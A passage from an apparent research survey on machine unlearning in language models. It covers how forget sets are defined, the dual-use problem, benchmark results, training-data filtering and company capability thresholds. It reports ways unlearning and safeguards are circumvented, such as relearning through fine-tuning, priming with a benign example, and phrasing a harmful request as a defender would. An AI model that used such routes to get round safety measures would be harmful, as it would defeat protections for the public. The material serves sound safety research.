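Maximal error can also be the wrong standard even for removing bias, because it makes sense only if every label in the forget set is wrong. Suppose a hiring model outputs either "interview" or "reject", and the forget set contains 500 applications from women that a prejudiced manager rejected. To reach the highest possible error, the model would have to output "interview" for all 500, including the applicants a fair manager would have rejected.

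Kurmanji and colleagues suggest in their introduction that, for outdated data, keeping the model accurate may matter most and traces of the old data may not matter at all. In their experiments, however, they group outdated information with bias and aim for maximal error. Neither approach fits every case, because a model should stop giving a withdrawn drug dose as current advice, but a doctor reading an old medical record may still need to know what the dose used to be.

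For language models, the usual reasons suggest tests like these:

| Reason | What success would mean | Who draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal to hold | The material no longer influences the weights | Legislators, differently in each country |
| Private | Nobody can recover the person's data or tell that the company deleted it | The person who asks, within data-protection law |
| Copyrighted | The model doesn't output anything too close to the work | Courts, case by case |
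| Dangerous | The model gives no substantial help to a person with stated skills and resources | Mostly the developer |
| Biased | The model treats groups fairly by a chosen measure | Partly discrimination law, otherwise the developer |
| False | The model stops asserting the claim and gives the correct one if it is known | Experts, where they agree |
| Outdated | The model gives the current answer and still knows that the old one was once right | Whoever keeps the relevant record |

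An outside definition helps but rarely settles every case. The European right to erasure has exceptions, such as when keeping the data serves the public interest or certain kinds of research. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because a request refers to identifiable pieces of data. They add that the law treats deletion as either done or not done, while existing checks give only probabilities. Illegal material may require removal even where suppression would otherwise be enough. Cooper and colleagues give child sexual abuse material as an important example and note that removing it still might not be enough to control the model's outputs.

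Danger has no comparable definition. A treaty can ban a weapon without saying how much chemistry a model may know.

The same document can also be undesirable for two reasons that require incompatible fixes. Suppose a leaked medical record wrongly states that Susan has diabetes. To correct the error, an engineer would train the model to output that she doesn't have it, but this is also information about her health. If privacy matters more, the model should give no information about whether she has diabetes, and some users may go on believing the false record.

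### Why "undesirable" may not pick out a target

Even when the company has decided why it wants information or behaviour removed, its instructions can fail to specify what the model should forget. The instructions may be ambiguous or vague, the answer may depend on context, or people may disagree about values. More information helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

An instruction is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. A company that sells a security assistant might tell the engineer to remove "offensive material". This could mean insults or offensive security, the trade's term for techniques used to attack computer systems. The two forget sets would have almost nothing in common. The engineer can resolve this with one question, because whoever wrote the instruction knows what they meant. The instruction "Forget Stephen King" requires more questions, but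 someone at the company can answer those too.

Vagueness is harder to remove. Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases, in which someone who knows the language and all the relevant facts still can't say whether the word applies. In the classic example, the sorites paradox, taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but taking grains one by one eventually leaves no sand at all.

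The engineer could build a similar series by starting with a bomb recipe that has 100 details, such as quantities and temperatures, and deleting one detail at a time. The complete recipe is clearly dangerous, and the last version, which says only that people make bombs from chemicals, is clearly harmless. But no single deletion seems to turn a dangerous text into a harmless one.

Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), argues that such a series has a sharp boundary but that nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), argues that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. If any of these views is right, the engineer could not find an exact boundary by studying the recipes for longer.

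Fine's account suggests a way to build the two sets. The engineer could put a recipe in the forget set if it is dangerous on every acceptable reading, put it in the retain set if it is harmless on every acceptable reading, and leave out the rest. But the forgetting method would still affect the recipes she left out, and "acceptable" also has borderline cases.

Measurements can narrow the choice of a cut-off but can't settle it. Suppose trials showed that a novice succeeds 3% of the time with version 40 of the recipe and 2.9% with version 41. The company would still have to pick a cut-off, as a government does when it sets a speed limit. It may deliberately set the cut-off too low. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one of Anthropic's most capable models, reports that the company's cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless or borderline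 requests "out of an abundance of caution".

In other cases, the text is clear but its acceptability depends on context. A list of the unpatched computers on a hospital's network is useful to the hospital's technicians but dangerous if an extortionist gets it. Knowing who is asking and why would usually be enough to decide whether an answer is acceptable, but the engineer compiles the forget set before anyone asks, and the model later receives only what the user chooses to type. Cooper and colleagues point out that people can also use an innocuous output to cause harm later, and that the developer would have to anticipate a potentially infinite number of such situations.

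People can also agree about the words, the facts and the context and still disagree about values. Suppose a model can write jokes about the founder of a religion. Two members of the policy team might agree about what the jokes say, who will read them and how many readers they will hurt, but disagree about whether avoiding that hurt matters more than the freedom to mock any religion. More research would help only if their disagreement depended partly on a factual question, such as whether the jokes lead to violence. Otherwise the company needs a procedure for deciding, such as a vote or a rule from a regulator, and the losing side may reasonably still think the result is wrong.

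Yoon and colleagues accept that this kind of subjectivity makes a precise forget set hard to write, but they don't consider that the main problem. They see the policy itself as the objective, so the developer has to specify the policy and then check that the model complies with it. They are right about disagreements over values, where a longer list of examples would only record the winning side's opinion in more detail. Their argument is less convincing for ambiguity, which a few well-chosen examples often clear up.

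### The dual-use argument

Context causes particular trouble when a developer changes the weights. The objection to making a model forget dual-use information goes roughly as follows:

1. The same information serves both harmful and legitimate ends.
2. A change to a model's weights applies to everyone who uses the model.
3. Removing the information from the weights therefore takes it from legitimate users as well as harmful ones.

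How often harmful and beneficial tasks require the same information depends on how finely one divides information. Someone designing a vaccine and someone planning an attack may both need to know how a virus enters a cell, but they don't need all the same laboratory details. Tasks can share a subject and most of their vocabulary without requiring the same facts. When a harmful task and a beneficial one do require the same facts, no choice of forget set will separate them.

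The second premise could mean that everyone gets the same weights, which is true if the company offers only one model. It could also mean that the changed model treats every request alike, but that doesn't follow from everyone getting the same weights. A model's output also depends on the prompt, so a developer could try to train the model to explain a computer worm to a network administrator but refuse to help someone spread one.

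The argument's practical conclusion would not apply to a model that did this, but only because the model still held the information. The developer would have suppressed a harmful use without removing any information. The argument is therefore still an objection to removal, and researchers have had to test how well a model can learn to suppress only the harmful use.

### Forgetting the harmful use and keeping the rest

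In *ConceptGuard* (August 2026), Kale and Harris built a test for this from 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples. The pairs cover 68 dual-use concepts, such as cybersecurity, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up secrets or access) and disinformation. The harmful answers came from an existing collection of GPT-3.5 outputs. GPT-5 labelled the concept in each and wrote a harmless counterpart. In one pair, the harmful request is for a script that steals sensitive user data, and the harmless one is for ways to protect such data on a network.

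They trained each model on both halves, then tried to make it forget the harmful half. Another language model scored the answers to harmful requests for harmfulness and the answers to harmless requests for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The separation score is helpfulness minus harmfulness. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
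|---|---|---|---|
| None of the ConceptGuard data | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half, plus refusals of the harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

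SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimisation, and UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions with the harmful words made less likely. Gradient ascent reduced harmfulness the most, but it made the model less helpful than it had been before any of this training. The other methods kept much of the helpfulness but left the harmfulness score at about 2.6 to 3.4 times its starting value. None of the methods came close to the model trained only on the harmless half.

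Some methods worked better on larger models. RMU's separation score rose from 0.26 on the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 on the one with 32 billion, though SimNPO stopped improving at 7 billion. Success also varied by concept, in ways a developer couldn't easily have predicted. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods on Llama.

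The pairs make the task easier than the dual-use argument implies. Someone who wants to protect data doesn't need a script for stealing it, so the harmful and harmless answers often contain different information about the same subject. Kale and Harris acknowledge that their harmless examples lean towards defence and education, and that differences in style between the two GPT models could also help a method tell harmful and harmless answers apart. They left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism. Two annotators checked whether the labelled concepts were dual-use and discarded any case that still seemed unclear after discussion, so the test has fewer of the borderline cases in which a developer would most need guidance.

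Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect harmless uses geometrically. The October paper starts from the fact that a layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers h, its current representation of the text, by a matrix of weights W. Ronchetti ran about 2,000 harmless ConceptGuard questions through each model and found the directions that account for 95% of the total squared size of these representations. An earlier measurement with only 100 questions had found that such directions took up about 8% of the available dimensions, on average, in the layers that Ronchetti went on to change. Measurements elsewhere in the models showed the share growing as the number of questions rose. If the columns of V are the directions to protect, the matrix

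P = I − VVᵀ

deletes the part of h that lies along them. The new training adds a change ΔW that acts only on what is left:

output = Wh + ΔW·P·h

Suppose h has just two numbers, and harmless questions always produce (1, 0). The protected direction is then the first axis, and P turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), so the training can't affect the answers to those questions. If a harmful request produces (0.9, 0.4), P turns it into (0, 0.4), and the training can change the model's answer through the second number. But if the harmful request also produced (1, 0), the training couldn't change that answer either. The dual-use problem therefore remains wherever good and bad uses produce the same h at that layer.

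In the main version of the method, Ronchetti used gradient ascent on 800 passages about cyberattacks, then tested each model on 519 new pairs of requests. The last two columns of the table show the share of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly on hazardous cybersecurity and on general knowledge. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Hazardous cyber questions | General knowledge |
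|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% to 3.9% | 49.3% to 48.0% | 73.9% to 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% to 23.3% | 41.1% to 40.6% | 57.1% to 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% to 99.6% | 42.7% to 42.1% | 58.0% to 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% to 66.9% | 38.4% to 28.1% | 52.4% to 32.3% |

On Qwen, the method sharply reduced harmful answers, but the model got only 26 fewer of the 1,987 cyber questions right, so the knowledge was still there. Granite did lose hazardous knowledge, but its general knowledge score also fell by 20 points. SmolLM had almost never refused anything before the training, and it didn't start afterwards. Ronchetti suggests that the training makes a technical answer less likely, and that a model that already tends to refuse then refuses instead. If so, the method mostly strengthens a policy that somebody had already taught the model.

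All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the harmless requests, but this figure counts answers whether or not they were correct, so it doesn't show that the models kept the expertise legitimate users need. Earlier conversation could also weaken the protection. In a separate test on Qwen, the changed model answered 1.5% of harmful requests made directly, but 15.8% when the attacker first showed it a harmless question and answer on the same subject. In a test of relearning, the cyber score didn't recover during 100 steps of further training, but it had fallen by only about one point.

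These experiments count against the stronger reading of the second premise, since they show that a model with one set of weights can treat related requests differently. But the model responds to the wording of a request and can't check the user's purpose, so an attacker may get the answer meant for a defender by phrasing the request as a defender would.

A company that runs the model itself can get information about users from outside the prompt. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic puts more permissive safeguards on Mythos and limits direct access to vetted people and organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that with Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, organisations whose biological research runs into the safeguards can apply for verification. These arrangements handle context better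 than a forget set can, because they let the company treat two people differently even if they type the same prompt. They offer no protection once someone has a copy of the weights, when forgetting would be most valuable.

### When a model can't recognise a hazard

Removing dangerous information can also harm people who don't intend to misuse it. For example, mixing bleach and ammonia gives off a toxic gas. A developer might reasonably include this fact in a forget set about making poisons at home. But if a user later asks for a stronger bathroom cleaner, a model that has lost the fact might suggest combining the two.

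The developer can't solve this by putting the warning in the retain set, because "never mix bleach and ammonia" contains the full instructions. Warnings are easier to separate from instructions when the hazard is more complicated. An airport guard can learn to recognise a bomb without learning to build one, and a model might stay able to recognise bombs while losing much of its knowledge of how to build them. Forgetting is therefore likely to be most harmful for simple hazards, which are also the ones an attacker could most easily look up elsewhere.

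Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning can also conflict with existing safety mechanisms, and give the example of a model that can't spot vulnerabilities in code. Refusals can suffer in the same way, because a model that has unlearned why a combination of ingredients is dangerous may be less likely to refuse when a user asks how to combine them.

There is little experimental evidence that forgetting an attack damages the knowledge needed to defend against it. ConceptGuard's harmless half includes protective questions, such as how to identify fake news. After gradient ascent, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.08 for helpfulness on this half, compared with 0.33 before any of the training. Losing defensive knowledge would lower this score, but gradient ascent also damages models generally, so the result doesn't isolate the effect. A better test would compare the model's warnings about the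 forgotten hazard with its warnings about similar hazards it wasn't trained to forget.

### Capability thresholds in company policy

Since the law doesn't define dangerous knowledge for them, developers write definitions into their own safety policies. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon.
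- A model has CB-2 capabilities if it could in effect replace rare expert talent, which the company considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (22 September 2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and found that it still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. The company had described its judgement about Mythos 5.1 as somewhat uncertain.

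These definitions are much more informative than "dangerous". CB-1 specifies a kind of user, a task and, loosely, an amount of help. Two evaluators could design similar trials from it and explain why their results differed. But "meaningfully" and "basic technical background" still have borderline cases. Suppose a person's chance of making a weapon would rise from 1% to 3% with one model's help, and from 40% to 50% with another's help on an easier weapon. The first model increases the chance by a larger factor (3 rather than 1.25) but by fewer percentage points (2 rather than 10). Which model helps more meaningfully depends on which measure is used, and the threshold doesn't specify one.

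The thresholds give an engineer even less guidance in choosing a forget set. They describe the effect of a whole model on a person, which is hard to attribute to individual documents. A thousand papers might together bring a model over CB-1 although no single paper makes a noticeable difference. The definition also doesn't specify how much legitimate biology the company would give up to bring a model back under the threshold.

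Anthropic uses the thresholds to help decide which safeguards a model needs, and decides separately what those safeguards should block. It deployed Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The thresholds can change too, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

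A company can loosen a filter on biology questions fairly quickly when it turns out to block too much. If the company had instead made the model forget that biology, it would have to restore an earlier version of the weights or teach the subject again. This is a good reason to be more cautious about removing borderline material than about filtering it, at least while the company controls access to the model.

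The CB-2 threshold is also difficult to address through forgetting because it concerns weapons that nobody has invented yet. An engineer can search for documents about known weapons, but there are none about these. A model might reach the threshold by combining ordinary scientific knowledge with unusually good judgement about experiments. The engineer could collect examples of that judgement, but most of them would come from legitimate research.

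## Data that stands in for the undesirable target

An engineer who can't collect examples of what a model should forget has to use a proxy. She might use papers about known pathogens in place of papers about weapons that nobody has invented, or a list of keywords in place of a judgement about each document. Most forget sets are proxies of this kind. A method can make the model forget the proxy completely and still leave some of the undesirable knowledge in place, or remove knowledge that the model should have kept.

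### Misses and overreach

Let T be the target, everything the company wants gone, and let P be what the proxy covers. If a method forgets P perfectly and changes nothing else, it can go wrong in two ways:

- The miss, T∖P, is the part of the target that the proxy leaves out. The model keeps it.
- The overreach, P∖T, is the harmless material that the proxy wrongly includes. The model loses it.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 training documents, of which 2,000 are hazardous. A filter flags 5,000 documents, and 1,800 of those are hazardous. It misses 200 hazardous documents and wrongly flags 3,200 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, is 1,800/2,000, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, is 1,800/5,000, or 36%.

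The filter sorts 99.66% of the documents correctly, but that figure is useless here because a filter that flagged nothing would sort 99.8% correctly. The filter wrongly flags only about one in 300 harmless documents, but its precision is low because there are 499 harmless documents for every hazardous one. If only 1,000 documents were hazardous and the filter's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 22%.

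Counting the documents a filter misses can also mislead the company about how much hazardous knowledge remains in the data. Suppose ten documents describe each hazardous technique, and the filter has a 10% chance of missing each one independently. At least one description then survives for about 65% of the techniques (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A model may need several descriptions to learn a technique, so it would probably learn fewer than 65% of them. But real misses aren't independent. A filter that looks for English technical terms will miss almost everything in Korean, including all ten descriptions of a technique that only Korean authors discuss.

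Mistakenly removing the 3,200 harmless documents does less harm because a model can learn most of what they contained from other documents. The exceptions are specialist facts that appear in few places, and a filter is most likely to remove such facts from fields closely related to the target.

### Where forget sets come from

When Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter in 2023, they described the target with the novels and a set of generic replacements for their distinctive terms. The novels alone would be a poor proxy because they leave out what people have written about the films and contain a good deal about trains, owls and boarding schools that the model should keep. The replacements reduce the second problem by marking words like "Quidditch", but not "train", as part of the target. But they can't mark a plot told in ordinary words, such as an orphan learning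 on his eleventh birthday that he is a wizard. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) later gave several methods the same target but used fan conversations and trivia questions as the forget set, so "forget Harry Potter" meant different things in the two experiments.

*Opt-Out* (2024) uses Wikipedia to stand in for the training data about a real person, because developers usually keep training data secret and isolating the part about one person would be extremely hard even with access. Its dataset has 15,651 forget examples about 20 subjects and 90,954 retain examples. Models have often memorised popular Wikipedia pages, so researchers can easily see whether forgetting has had an effect. But someone who asks a company to erase her data may care much less about what Wikipedia says than about an old address on an obscure forum. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*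 (2024) distinguishes the target set from the forget set that the method receives, and treats a perfect match between them as an ideal.

The best-known forget corpus for dangerous knowledge accompanies the WMDP benchmark's multiple-choice questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that its biology forget set contains 24,453 papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, including the papers behind the benchmark's questions. The retain set contains 66,360 papers on general biology. It excludes the forget papers and was filtered by keyword to remove the benchmark's topics, but neither the keywords nor a list matching papers to questions has been published.

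Because the forget set includes the papers that the test questions are based on, a method that makes a model forget the set well should lower the test score whether or not it removes other dangerous biology. The corpus also deliberately leaves out the most dangerous knowledge. It is meant to be a fairly harmless substitute, since a collection of real weapon instructions would be dangerous to assemble and share. Anyone who uses it is relying on the method to extend forgetting from the published papers to related, more dangerous knowledge. Almost all of the corpus consists of scientific papers, but a model can also learn biology from lectures, news articles and exam questions.

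Some forget sets contain text that the model may never have seen. Liu and colleagues, who remove harmful behaviour by subtracting a task vector, argue that no realistic forget set could include all the harmful information in a language model's training data. They therefore take harmful questions and answers from an existing collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, without asking whether the model trained on them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) generally defines a forget set in the same way, as examples that show an unwanted capability and need not be part of the training data. An engineer can then write whatever examples she needs, but she can't judge the result by retraining without them, because removing text that was never in the training data leaves that data unchanged.

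Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, use both kinds of proxy. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train a separate classifier to recognise prompts about the target. The system then distorts the model's internal representation of those prompts before the model answers. To forget a particular person or a copyrighted text, they train the classifier on the whole forget set, which they consider a full representation of the target. For hazardous knowledge, they train it on synthetic examples and use the real forget set only for evaluation. They set the classifier's threshold to minimise false positives and false negatives on another set of labelled prompts, so the boundary of the target depends on who wrote and labelled those prompts.

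In software, the undesirable target can be defined much more clearly. Programmers use libraries of ready-made functions, and a library's maintainers sometimes declare a function outdated. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) started with 145 outdated functions from eight Python libraries, each with its official replacement. They collected real pieces of code for a model to complete, asked each model for five completions, and kept an example only if the model used the outdated function. This avoids training a model against something it doesn't do. The forget sets for the three models they tested had 3,043, 2,117 and 2,586 examples, and each set covered between 76 and 81 functions.

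The check can miss rare behaviour, though. If a model uses an outdated function in 5% of its completions, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that it won't appear in any of the five. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand requests, a company that tests it with a thousand requests would still miss that answer 37% of the time.

### Filtering the training data

Before training a model, a developer can remove the proxy from its training data. This provides the clearest evidence about proxies, because researchers can count what a filter removes, though it isn't unlearning in the usual sense. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on dangerous biology with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on 50 billion more with a larger share of scientific and instructional text.

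Their filter works in two stages:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3, reads papers from the WMDP forget set and lists technical terms that would be unusual in ordinary text. It then checks that each term is relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.
2. If a document contains at least two of these terms, a smaller language model trained as a classifier reads it and gives it a score. The filter removes the document if the score is above a chosen threshold.

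A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two of the terms. A random sample from the list includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly", so the filter could easily remove a page explaining vaccination to patients. The strict filter removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94%. If that is close to the true share of hazardous documents, about eight in nine of the documents the strict filter removed were harmless.

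O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, so for their main two-stage filter they lowered the score at which a document counted as dangerous to 0.0105. In the later phase of training, this raised the share of documents removed from about 2% to 5%. The target was also narrow, so the classifier's training examples include papers on attacking computer systems that were labelled harmless because the filter was meant to find biology.

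The researchers measured the keyword list on two test sets. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents in both, with a precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other. Both test sets probably inflated the recall. One used papers from the WMDP corpora, along with versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, which probably kept many of the same terms. The other added web documents, but the researchers had drawn these from documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so all 1,027 hazardous web documents in that test counted as catches. The test therefore can't measure the most important kind of miss, hazardous web documents that contain fewer than two of the terms.

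The filters made the models worse at the hazardous questions, which come from WMDP. Each row below describes one model. For the multiple-choice column, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. "Answers scored separately" means that the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, so for that column they dropped questions that make sense only with all the options in view. Guessing would score 25% in both WMDP columns.

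| Filter on the web text | Filter in the later phase | Hazardous questions, multiple choice | Hazardous questions, answers scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
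| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

The models lost nearly all the knowledge that one version of the test could detect, while their general knowledge scores fell by less than two percentage points. In the later phase, filtering by keywords alone removed nearly twice as many documents as adding the classifier, with no consistent benefit, so much of that excess removal seems to have been unnecessary. The scores of 34% to 37% on the multiple-choice version are harder to explain. The models may have learned from documents the filter missed, inferred answers from the biology they retained, or still been able to guess well.

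The effect lasted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on about 300 million tokens from the WMDP forget set, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added protection after training. One such protection, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model only on Wikipedia text. The filtered models had less to recover because they had learned less. However, they could still use dangerous information from a prompt, and they answered well when it included a passage containing the answer.

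O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the hazardous papers with false text, much as the Harry Potter experiment used invented terms. A language model rewrote the forget papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious. Adding this text gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often improved the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suggest that the biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the test, and that errors inserted one document at a time didn't create a coherent false belief.

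Filtering seems to work less well when the target is a propensity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. A common explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explanation applies to propensities such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge, but not to scientific facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. This is a reasonable guess, and it fits with how hard it is to find the documents that teach a model to persuade or plan, but their experiments don't test it directly.

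O'Brien and colleagues say they don't try to settle where acceptable biology ends, and they use the WMDP questions as their target. Their recall and precision figures therefore compare the filter with labels from the same benchmark and from a language model, and would be different if the target were based on a different idea of danger. Outsiders know even less about commercial filters. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data by the time of the study, but the researchers found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

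### The retain set is a proxy too

The engineer also uses examples, called the retain set, to represent what the model should keep. Nobody can list everything harmless that a model knows, so these examples need to cover the knowledge that forgetting is most likely to damage.

Adding more retain examples doesn't necessarily help. *RA²* (2026) varied the number of Wikipedia passages in the retain set but kept the total number of passages shown to the model, counting repeats, the same. The model scored 56.6% on MMLU with 500 passages and 56.0% with only 25. Sizes in between scored from 52.9% to 55.9%, with no steady trend. Results on tasks closer to the forgotten subject also went up and down. A few Wikipedia passages seem to be enough to keep a model from losing its general abilities, but adding hundreds more does little to protect its knowledge of neighbouring biology.

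Forgetting tends to do the most damage to the model's answers on retain examples close to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how far each retain example was from the forget examples in the model's internal representation, then compared the model's answers before and after forgetting. The answers to the closest examples changed most. The paper's remedy is to show the model those examples more often during training.

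Questions that are close for a model may not be ones a person would consider related. They might be close because they share a sentence structure rather than a subject. In that case, a model made to forget the answer to "Where was Susan born?" could get worse at "Where was Marie Curie born?" before it gets worse at describing what Susan's brother does for a living. An engineer who chose the retain set by subject, and so protected only facts about Susan's relatives and colleagues, would miss much of the damage.

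Choosing the nearest examples automatically is also risky, because the documents closest to the forget set may include hazardous ones that the filter missed. In the example with a million documents, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents would contain 0.2 hazardous ones on average. If the engineer instead samples 1,000 at random from the 2,000 unflagged documents closest to the forget set, and all 200 missed documents are among those 2,000, her retain set would contain about 100 hazardous documents, and she would be training the model to retain their content. She can avoid this only by reading the nearby documents or having someone else judge them, which is the work the filter was supposed to spare her.

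Some questions belong to both sets. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that must forget how to make biological weapons and is then asked whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon. They argue that it isn't clear what a good model should answer. A doctor would probably expect the ordinary medical answer, but a model trained to avoid discussing the toxin might not give it.

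Hu and colleagues tested a simpler kind of overlap by joining a question the model should no longer answer to an unrelated one that it should. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared in the changed model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for gradient ascent:

| Target | Harmless question alone | Harmless question joined to a forgotten one |
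|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 200 famous people | 0.25 | 0.09 |

In one example, a model that had been trained with a related method to forget hazardous biology was asked about norovirus and then, in the same prompt, about Euler's theorem in number theory. It started to answer the question about the virus, then produced meaningless symbols and never reached the theorem. When asked about the theorem alone, it gave a reasonable, if garbled, account.

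The table probably overstates the harm. Hu and colleagues don't report how the original model scores on the joint questions, and any model may give a shorter or differently worded answer when asked two things at once. Joining two unrelated questions is also a crude imitation of real use, as they acknowledge. But the example still shows a failure that separate tests of forgetting and retention would miss.

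### When a small part of the forget set is enough

O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the WMDP benchmark's datasets and tests. Yet Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, point out that RMU, the method published alongside the WMDP corpus, used only the first 600 articles. They looked for a coreset, a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole, by taking random samples of 1%, 5% and 10% of the biology forget set and applying RMU to a model with 7 billion parameters.

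With enough training, the 5% sample lowered the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions almost as much as the full set did, and general knowledge held up as well. The result also held for negative preference optimisation and for MUSE, a benchmark with Harry Potter books and news articles as its targets. More sophisticated ways of choosing the sample made little difference. But Pal and colleagues note that further training may restore the knowledge more easily when a small sample was used to remove it.

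The small samples needed more passes. RMU normally goes through its forget set once, while the 1% sample needed over 70 passes. But 70 passes through 1% of the data equal about 70% of one pass through all of it, so the total amount of training was similar. The method needed a certain amount of training, but it didn't need most of the variety in the corpus.

RMU therefore cannot have been undoing the influence of particular papers, because the effect of the other 95% would have remained, much as a classifier stayed poisoned after retraining without most of the poisoned images. RMU must have done something broader. It may have inferred a concept from a few examples, as concept removal requires, or learned to react to a superficial cue that the papers share.

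Pal and colleagues found that keywords extracted from the forget set produced much of the forgetting on their own, and conclude that a small set of influential words drives current methods. If so, the proxy is any text that contains those words, whatever the engineer intended when she chose the papers. It would include a patient's question about Botox but miss a dangerous procedure described in plain language or under an invented name.

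Hu and colleagues provide further evidence for this. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong answer in each with a term from the forget set. In an algebra question, for instance, they used "Mpro", an enzyme found in coronaviruses. This shouldn't make the question harder, but the accuracy of a model trained to forget with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Models trained with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or SCRUB scored about the same as before. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods had made the terms so improbable that wrong answers containing them were easier to rule out. If so, these models were also responding to the word, though in a less damaging way.

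RMU may have learned more than words despite these results. A random 5% of the corpus might be enough simply because the corpus is repetitive, since its papers cover a handful of related topics. A thousand more papers about the same viruses would then add little information about where the boundary lies. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare the model's performance on hazardous passages that use none of the characteristic terms and harmless passages that use many. A model that had learned the concept should fail only on the hazardous passages.

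An engineer also should not conclude that she needs to collect only a twentieth as much data, because Pal and colleagues drew their samples at random from a set that experts had already assembled. The first papers she finds might all concern one virus. If she has a representative sample, she would probably learn more from adding borderline cases to both sets than from adding typical papers to the forget set.

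### Working with incomplete labels

Researchers have also designed methods that expect the labels to be incomplete. A filter that misses 200 hazardous documents lets all of them train the model in the ordinary way. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to contain the damage by deciding in advance where the model will store the unwanted knowledge:

1. Before training, the developer reserves some of the model's weights for the target.
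2. During training, documents with the target label change only the reserved weights.
3. After training, she erases those weights and keeps the rest.

This can help with unlabelled documents. Once the reserved weights have learned to predict biology text, the other weights have less to learn from an unlabelled biology article. Some of what the model learns from the article may therefore also end up in the reserved weights and disappear when the developer erases them.

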